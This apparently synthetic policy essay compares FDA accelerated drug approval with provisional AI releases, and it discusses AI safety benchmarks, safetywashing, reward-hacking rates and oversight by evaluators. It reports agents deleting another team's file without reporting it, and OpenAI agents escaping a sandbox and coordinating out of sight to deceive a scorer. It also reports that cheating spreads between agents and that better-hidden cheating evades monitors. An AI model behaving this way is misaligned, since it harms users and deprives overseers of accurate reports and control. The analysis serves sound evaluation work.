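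The FDA appears to be using its new powers. In March 2024 it declined to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug from Regeneron, and the company said that the only obstacle was enrolment in the confirmatory trials. The reform worked as Congress intended, but patients had to wait for a drug that might help them. Pepaxto was the first drug that the FDA removed under the quicker procedure, though it was not much of a test. In the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why journalists should scrutinize the FDA’s accelerated drug approval process*, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research describes the decision as relatively easy.

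Most companies now withdraw without contesting the decision. GSK announced Blenrep's withdrawal within days of its failed trial, and Jazz did not contest the second Zepzelca result. Of all the cancer uses withdrawn up to August 2024, only Avastin and Pepaxto needed a formal hearing or appeal. But the reform doesn't fully explain this. By the dates on the FDA's list, 14 cancer uses lost their approval in 2021 and 2022, before the law could have had much effect, and nine in 2023 and 2024. The agency had begun to review doubtful approvals in public in April 2021, and that pressure seems to have achieved a good deal without new powers.

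Herder doubted that new rules would be enough while the agency's priorities stayed the same. He proposed stopping the review clock on an application until the company and the FDA had agreed on the design of the confirmatory study. More radically, he proposed that a body independent of the company and the FDA should design the studies and decide which drugs had shown enough benefit to stay on the market. Congress adopted neither proposal. The second would have relieved the FDA of the awkward job of judging whether its own approvals had failed.

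### Studies that are still overdue

Before the reform, companies often missed their deadlines. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, describes a study by Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues in which 54% of 177 confirmatory trials missed their due date. The trials were for uses approved between 2012 and mid-2021. In the more recent comparison of single-arm approvals, 18 (27%) of the 67 American cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in August 2025 were past their trial deadlines, compared with 4 of 78 in China. Deshmukh's team also counted late trials that companies had since completed, so the two American figures don't show that lateness has halved.

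A much larger set of studies is unrelated to accelerated approval. For example, the FDA can order a company to investigate a known safety risk or to test a drug in children. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026), published by KFF Health News in September 2026, analyzed these and other required studies of drugs and medical devices and found hundreds behind schedule or overdue.

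The main example in that article is Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021 over the objections of some of its own experts. The agency required a safety study of 300 patients, but by the autumn of 2025 the company had enrolled 21. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused, and liver damage was one of the risks the study was supposed to measure. Tavneos did not have an accelerated approval, so its case is not evidence of how well the 2022 reform works, but it does show how easily a required study can stall once a product is on sale.

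Official figures look better. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, reports that most manufacturers met their obligations in the 2024 financial year. Hayes describes a study by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues, which found that companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them. Hundreds of studies could still be late if the total is large enough. The figures also combine quick, routine studies with the long trials that accelerated approval depends on, so the overall rate can be high even when the trials that matter most to patients are late.

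### When a withdrawn drug came back

Removing a drug can also go wrong, as the case of Mylotarg (gemtuzumab ozogamicin) shows. Mylotarg carries a toxic chemical to leukaemia cells, and the FDA gave it accelerated approval in May 2000 for older patients with acute myeloid leukaemia whose disease had returned. The FDA required a randomised trial in its approval letter but left the design to the company. The trial did not start until 2004. The researchers stopped it early, after about five years, because the drug showed no benefit and some patients who took it had died from its toxic effects. In June 2010 Pfizer agreed to withdraw the drug.

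Other researchers kept studying it with a different dosing schedule. Two new trials showed that patients benefited and that some lived longer. In September 2017 the FDA gave regular approval to a lower-dose version.

The 2010 withdrawal rightly stopped doctors from giving a dose that killed some patients without any proven advantage. But the trial had tested only one way of using the drug, and many people took its failure as evidence against the drug itself. For seven years, patients whom the lower dose might have helped could hardly get it outside research. A follow-up programme that compared several doses soon after 2000 might have spared patients the harmful dose and kept the drug available.

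Blenrep came back faster. GSK withdrew it from the US market in early 2023 and brought it back in 2025, after new trials in which patients took it with two other drugs instead of alone.

In 2021 Jazz defended Zepzelca by arguing that the failed trial had used the wrong dose. The same argument turned out to be true of Mylotarg but false of Zepzelca, and nobody could have known that without further trials. The FDA handled the wait differently in the two cases. Zepzelca stayed on sale for almost six years after its first failure, so the patients who took it bore the risk that it was no better than older chemotherapy. Mylotarg was off the market for seven years, so patients bore the risk of going without a drug that could have helped them.

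## What would show that one AI system is safer than another?

Doctors eventually learned from a trial that patients lived no longer on Zepzelca than on older chemotherapy. A developer that claims its AI system is safer than a rival's has no such measurement, because the most serious harms, such as a pandemic started with an AI system's help, are rare or have not happened yet. The running example assumed chances of 4% and 8%, but no existing test produces figures like these. Developers instead test something easier to observe.

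### Tests as surrogates

AI safety tests are surrogate endpoints, meaning they measure something that is supposed to predict harm, as tumour shrinkage is supposed to predict survival in cancer trials. A test result is useful only if systems that do better on the test also do less harm, and results on every common kind of test can improve without any reduction in harm.

| Test result | Harm it stands in for | How it can improve while the harm remains |
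|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate: how often a model declines dangerous requests | Someone uses the model to build a weapon | Attackers rephrase the request or use another model |
| Cheating rate: how often an agent breaks the rules of a task | An agent evades human control in important work | The model learns to avoid only the shortcuts that testers look for |
| Alignment score: how closely a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions | A model works against the people in charge of it | Training teaches the model to give the answers that the test rewards |

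Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Such training would improve a model's scores without making it safer. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Scores that mostly measured ability

A safety score can also rise simply because a model is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often this happened. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and medical questions. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, so they used it as an overall ability score.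 Finally, they ranked the models by ability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
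| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety test with a correlation with ability near 80% was hardly distinguishable from another ability test. A company could raise its score on such a test by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". Their example is Google DeepMind, which reported results from one part of a bias test as a safety measure. That part had a 76.8% correlation with ability, and the test's makers had included it only as an ordinary question-answering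 exercise for comparison.

The formula used to measure a property can matter as much as which property is measured. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, one measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other 20.1%.

The models in this study are now very old for this field, and the correlations may have changed. But the method still works, and the results suggest caution about what a good score can prove. More capable systems make fewer careless mistakes, so a customer may be right to consider one safer for medical advice. The score is still poor evidence that its developer takes more care, and the same ability can make the system more dangerous when someone misuses it. A low correlation with ability doesn't guarantee a good test either, since the test may measure nothing useful.

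### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results for many developers' models on the same tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system instead of doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

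The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated, and averages this share over the scenarios. The table shows seven of the 20 models.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
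| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top two models and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be sampling error, so someone choosing an agent for ordinary computer work has good reason to expect less cheating from either of the top two. Their order is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%. If Fable 5.2's interval is similar, its true rate could be close to Astra's.

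The average also doesn't show whether cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across all of them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A developer may be able to fix cheating in a single scenario, but occasional cheating on every kind of task is harder to fix and harder for customers to guard against.

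These results make it hard to rank developers rather than individual models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more often than Google's Gemini 4 Neon, but an older Google model came last. The order also depends on which risk is tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

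A ranking of AI models by how often a single attempt gets past their safeguards is weak evidence of how well they would withstand a determined attacker. For biological weapons, Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt has a 2.9% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would get through at least once 95% of the time with Astra and 99.8% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who got past a safeguard would still need much more to have a weapon.

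Cheating is also difficult to count. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, says its figures show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. Missed cases can reverse a comparison. Suppose two models both cheat in 10% of runs, and a monitor catches nine-tenths of one model's cheating but only half of the other's, which is better hidden. Their scores would be 9% and 5%, so the more deceptive model would look safer. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) reduces this problem by planting shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent takes one, but this method can count only the shortcuts researchers thought to plant.

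### From cheating to catastrophe

Cawley argues in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) that cheating on a minor task matters mainly as a warning. Some evidence supports this. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A month earlier, an attempt by OpenAI agents to cheat on a cybersecurity test had led directly to harm outside it, when they escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

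These cases make the link plausible, but they do not show how strong it is. The harm depends on what an agent does when it cheats as well as how often it cheats. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the consequences could grow even at a constant cheating rate, because more capable models could find more damaging methods that are harder to detect. By Gray Swan's figures, Grok 4.7 cheats about 64 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. For Astra to do as much harm over the same number of tasks, its average cheat would have to be about 64 times as harmful. That could happen if customers gave Astra much more important work, but it is a large difference to offset. Fable 5.2 cheats only about five times as often as Astra, and differences in ability or use could more easily offset that.

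An agent may also cheat less because it can finish the tasks honestly. The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. Researchers could apply Ren and colleagues' method to the tracker to see how closely cheating is related to ability. If the two are closely related, these agents may cheat more when customers give them tasks they can't complete.

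To find out how well such tests predict harm, researchers would need to pool results from many models, as others did with trials of cancer drugs. They would record how often each model behaved badly in tests before release and in real use afterwards, then check whether the models with higher rates in tests also had higher rates in use. Published evidence of this kind is scarce.

The closest experimental evidence is about agents working together. In 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% of agents cheated, and 34% did even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On new problems, 70% of agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated again,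 compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A cheating rate measured on agents working alone can therefore greatly understate how often the same agents cheat in a team. Vaid's experiments were also tests, so they cannot show how often teams cheat in practice, but they give a strong reason to test a system in the arrangement customers will use.

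Records of real incidents don't yet allow a fair comparison between AI systems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, and its AI classifier rates 121 of them as severe. The reports are unverified. Nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so a popular model that rarely misbehaves could generate more reports than a little-used one that often does.

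### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a system has never failed in testing. Let *p* be its true chance of failure on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

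| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 125 (25 scenarios, five times each) | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

These limits assume that the tester sees no failures. With one failure, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000. Even that bound may not be reassuring, because a system used a million times a day could stay within it and fail 100 times a day.

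AI developers can repeat a test far more cheaply than drug companies can recruit patients, so 30,000 runs may be affordable, but making those runs independent is harder. If a tester repeats 30 scenarios 1,000 times each, and the system behaves the same way every time it meets the same scenario, the tester has learned about only 30 situations. The upper limit for new situations of the same kind is then about 10%. The rule also doesn't cover kinds of situations that the tester did not think to include.

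Showing that one system fails less often than another takes even more runs. Suppose the careful developer's system fails once in 10,000 runs and the rival's fails twice. A tester would need about 235,000 runs of each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Catastrophes should be much rarer, so testers can't feasibly do enough ordinary runs to tell which system is less likely to cause one.

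### "No worse than the rival"

A developer that cannot show that its system is safer may try to show that it is no worse. Drug companies do this with non-inferiority trials, often when a new drug has some other advantage, such as being easier to take. The company chooses a margin in advance and must show that any shortfall is smaller than that margin. An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference is not enough, because a trial that is too small will often miss a real difference.

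Suppose the rival's system fails in 5% of runs and the margin is two percentage points. A tester runs each system 1,000 times, and the new one fails in 5.5% of runs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −1.5 to 2.5 points. The new system does not pass, because it could be more than two points worse. If the tester finds the same rates in 5,000 runs of each system, the interval narrows to about −0.4 to 1.4 points, and the new system passes.

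If each new system is compared with the one before it, small declines can add up, as in the earlier example of four releases. With a two-point margin, the failure rate can rise from 5% to 15% after five comparisons. This is close to the worst case, since a system that is truly two points worse would pass only about one time in 40. A slower decline is much more likely. If testers ran each system 20,000 times, one that was truly one point worse than its predecessor would pass more than 90% of the time. Five such releases, each of which had passed a large, properly run test, would double the failure rate to 10%.

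A fixed comparator prevents this. If every release must be within two points of the original 5%, the limit stays at 7% however many releases there are. But the comparator can go out of date. If the best systems in the field improve until they fail in only 1% of runs, a system that fails in 6% can still pass. Testers also have to keep the old system available and run it again whenever the tasks change.

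In a race, it is natural to compare a new system with the latest rival, because customers would otherwise use that rival. This is the right comparison for working out what happens if the careful developer's system replaces the rival's. But if the latest rival is also the safety standard, one careless release can lower the requirement for every company that follows. A better standard is the safest system so far, because it changes only when safety improves.

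Even a perfect non-inferiority result would not justify joining a race to make it safer. In the earlier break-even calculation, displacing the rival has no benefit if the two systems are equally risky. A developer that gives this reason for joining has to show that its system is safer, and by enough to make up for the extra haste its entry causes.

### METR's review of a low-risk claim

Companies cannot measure the rate of catastrophes, so they have to argue from indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a detailed argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In February it had rated it as very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

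The argument has eight main claims. Some are about the models, for example that they probably do not have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour would probably have been noticed. Others are about protection, for example that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned in some situations. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Models might be hiding more ability or recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes, and dangerous tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow.

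In October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

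The argument that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe stops applying as models improve. It also does little to show that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, because a rival with a less capable model could make the same argument, perhaps with more justification, even if it had hardly any safeguards. To support a claim to be safer than rivals, Anthropic would need good evidence about its safeguards and training. METR found Anthropic's argument weakest in those areas.

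The doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk is just as serious. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the method would often miss a higher one. As an invented example, suppose a reader is 80% confident that the risk is low, and an assessment finds low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is higher. A finding of low risk should then raise the reader's confidence only to about 84%. If the assessment missed a higher risk just 10% of the time, the same finding should raise it to about 97%.

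Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

METR has raised similar doubts about Anthropic's claims on automated research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

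### Who can compare developers?

Anthropic's policy requires it to report what it knows about competitors' safeguards if it relies on marginal risk, but it cannot inspect those safeguards. Independent testers can run the same tests on every company's released models, but they cannot easily see inside the companies, where important safety failures can occur.

Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but The Next Web found in Anthropic's own August report that the filters did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026. A tester who measured refusals in the public product during those eleven months could still have given Anthropic excellent marks. Comparing companies by their published failures can also mislead, because a company that looks for its mistakes and admits them can appear less safe than one that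 does neither.

Companies have some good reasons to keep safety information secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets embedded evaluators, including a team from METR, see this information and publish their conclusions. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

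This helps, but readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a legitimate concern in a race, but removing evidence for this reason can also hide material that would embarrass the company.

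Cotra, who works with METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, so investigators should concentrate on producing better evidence. Publishing it would let outside scientists form their own views and help the public tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. It would also help competitors, who struggle to share details privately for social and legal reasons and so learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what is public. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. Her argument is strongest for evidence about whether safeguards work, which usually reveals less about how to build a more powerful model than evidence about the speed of a company's research does.

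Evaluators also need to be independent. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science, and *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are no reason to think Gray Swan's figures are wrong, and it publishes detailed results for others to analyse. But it keeps the test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are realistic.

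Government testers do not depend on developers for their income, and they can examine several companies' models in the same way. The UK institute found cheating in every leading model it tested on cybersecurity tasks. A full comparison would combine tests like these with access to each company's internal safeguards.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to this than most assessments. METR examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period, and it noted any important evidence the companies had asked it to leave out. However, xAI, whose Grok 4.7 later cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs, did not take part. Developers with weak safeguards have little reason to volunteer for such a comparison, even though they are the rivals a careful developer most needs to be compared with.

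## What conditions should a provisional AI release carry?

No test yet shows which of two AI systems is less likely to cause a catastrophe, so any developer releasing a powerful system now is acting on incomplete evidence. Drug regulators also approve some drugs early on incomplete evidence, and they attach duties to those approvals. Their experience suggests seven conditions for a provisional AI release.

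| Condition | What went wrong with drugs |
|---|---|
| A named comparator and a margin | Most early cancer trials had no comparison group |
| A follow-up study under way before release | Many confirmatory trials started more than a year after approval |
| Dated milestones with consequences | Companies missed the due date in 54% of one group of trials |
| Limited exposure | Drugs that later failed made up about a quarter of new treatments for the patients who could take them |
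| A result that ends permission | Makena stayed on sale for four years after its trial failed |
| Expiry unless renewed | Zepzelca's first failed trial settled nothing, and sales continued for more than five years |
| A judge other than the developer | Companies explained away bad results, sometimes correctly and sometimes not |

The 2022 reform strengthened the second and third conditions for drugs, but the FDA's accelerated approvals still have no expiry date, so every delay in ending one favours the company. The European Union's closest equivalent, conditional marketing authorisation, lasts one year, and the company has to apply for renewal. With an expiry date, however, a good product can lapse if the review is slow, so the judge also needs a deadline.

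A regulator could limit how many times a system is used at each stage of release, based on how many runs it has completed without a failure. By the rule of three, *n* runs without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. If the regulator will tolerate one expected failure at that rate in the next stage, that stage can have at most *n*/3 uses, so 30,000 clean test runs would justify 10,000 real uses. If those are also clean, the total rises to 40,000, and the next stage can have about 13,300. Each stage can be a third larger than the last, and after 16 clean stages the next could have about a million uses. This works only if someone notices every failure and later uses resemble earlier ones. It suits harms such as deleted files, where one more failure is bearable, but not harms where even one failure would be unacceptable.

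### A worked release record

The careful developer in the running example has good safeguards against known misuse but does not know how its system behaves when working alone for days. Its rival is four months behind. The invented record below applies all seven conditions to the developer's release. A "serious error" is an action that destroys data, spends money or exposes private information without permission.

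| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and use | Version 4 of the developer's agent, for office work and programming. A person must approve any action that deletes data, spends money or contacts outsiders |
| Before release | The judge accepts the evidence that the safeguards against biological misuse work and that thieves cannot easily copy the model |
| Comparator | Version 3, the safest system on sale, which makes a serious error in about 2% of multi-day tasks. Version 4 may be at most one percentage point worse |
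| Follow-up study | 8,000 multi-day tasks from volunteer customers with backups, split at random between the two versions. Reviewers do not know which version did the work. The first 500 tasks finish before release |
| Milestones | 3,000 tasks by day 30, all 8,000 by day 90, published results by day 100 |
| Exposure | Up to 100,000 customers, on the developer's own computers, with no downloads. Unsupervised work happens only in the study. The developer's staff work under the same limits and cannot use Version 4 to build more capable models before day 60 |
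| What ends permission | The study shows that Version 4 is more than one point worse, Version 4 breaks out of the systems it may use, or the developer misses a milestone by two weeks. Access stops within 48 hours and stays off during any appeal |
| Expiry | Day 120, unless the judge renews permission after reading the study |
| Judge | A public body that every developer funds through a levy. It sees all the evidence, and the officials who decide on renewal are not the ones who allowed the release |

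If the two versions are equally safe, a study of this size has about a 90% chance of showing that Version 4 is within the margin. But if Version 4 makes serious errors in 2.6% of tasks in the study and Version 3 in 2.0%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. Version 4 could then be anywhere from slightly safer than Version 3 to more than a percentage point worse.

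A drug company with a result like that could keep selling while it argued about the dose. Here, permission lapses on day 120, and the developer can apply again with a larger study or a more closely supervised version. The lapse covers only one way of using the model, so a modified version could still be approved later, as Mylotarg was at a lower dose.

One objection is that day 120 is about when the rival arrives. If Version 4 is safe but its permission lapses because a study is inconclusive, its customers may move to the weaker system that the release was supposed to displace. The judge could reduce this risk by renewing permission for fewer customers while the study continues. The risk largely disappears if the rival also needs a release record.

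A developer could adopt most of this record without waiting for a law, by choosing a comparator, starting a study, publishing dates and capping the number of users. Binding itself to stop is much harder, because it can change its own policy. It also cannot be its own outside judge.

### What governments already ask for

The broadest agreement among American developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

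- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), also covers models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents of roughly that kind.

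The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements or penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It only partly provides for an outside judge, because each company chooses its own evaluator, which assesses whether the controls work rather than whether the model should be on sale. It has no comparator, no follow-up study and no result that would end a release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising self-regulation, and reports that Amodei called it only "a start" while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Its main merit is its membership. xAI has signed up to outside evaluation under the Accord, after staying out of METR's comparison of companies earlier in the year. The text also leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law.

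The US government has a separate scheme for testing models before release. According to PPC Land, an order Trump signed in June 2026 set a 30-day review period, after industry objected to a draft that proposed 90 days. Goryachev (2026) notes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that companies decide whether to submit a model, and that the threshold for submission is classified.

The government has nevertheless shown that it can get a model off the market quickly. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The FDA, which had detailed published rules, took years to remove some drugs. Officials acted on these AI models within weeks, but with few rules and little transparency. A company cannot plan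 for a withdrawal if it does not know the criteria, and the public cannot tell whether the reason was safety.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act is due to impose similar duties from January 2027. Both state laws apply their main requirements to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, as Lawfare notes.

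| Scheme | Who judges safety | What can stop a release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company, its board and an evaluator it chooses | Nothing in the text | None |
| EU AI Act | The company first, then the European Commission | The Commission can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
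| California's SB 53 | The company | Nothing in the law | $1 million per violation |

The European law comes closest to the release record because an outside body, the European Commission, can assess a model and withdraw it. But a model stays on the market until the Commission acts, as a drug does until the FDA acts, and the developer does not have to run a confirmatory study by a fixed date. California's law is more useful for the information it produces than for its penalty, which is small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

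### Amodei's principles and Anthropic's delay

Amodei wants Congress to go further. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei proposed on 30 November: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model. The government could block its training, internal use or commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

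An earlier version of the plan was modeled on aviation. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases*, it would require testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and for companies above certain levels of AI revenue or research spending.

These principles would supply an outside judge and a power to stop, the two conditions that a company cannot credibly impose on itself. They would also cover the period before release, which the FDA's early-approval rules do not. None of the five is a follow-up study with a deadline or a permission that expires. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a generally critical commentary, agrees with Amodei on two further points: states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and a company that complies with the new rules should still be liable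 for harm it causes through carelessness. The second point matters for a provisional release because a developer might otherwise treat official permission as a defence in court.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next models. It had planned to start in November and will now wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. More than 100 staff, including several senior capabilities leaders, are moving to safety and security. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training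 any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would set this wait at 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time such measures would gain. The figures in the first three rows of the table come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and those in the last row come from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In the latter paper, "intelligence explosion" means very rapid progress once AI systems do most AI research.

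| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for the same two milestones |
| 15% limit on computing power for capability research | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

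The training delay gains so little because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with existing models during it and later make up much of the lost time. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. These estimates are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the one for the training delay is slightly too low.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since only a few months usually separate the leading American companies. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, which measures the benefit to everyone else rather than how much of its lead Anthropic gives up. Six weeks of lead would be a lot to give up for two or three days if delay were the only purpose, but Anthropic gives better security and alignment as its main reasons, and the AI Futures estimate does not measure either. The value of the pause therefore depends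 mostly on what the staff achieve before January, which the embedded evaluators are well placed to report.

### Permission before release

In the release record, the judge has to allow the release in the first place. This is a form of approval regulation, in which a company cannot sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has accepted experiments that show it is safe. *Certified Safe* sets out such a scheme for frontier AI, based on how US regulators certify types of aircraft:

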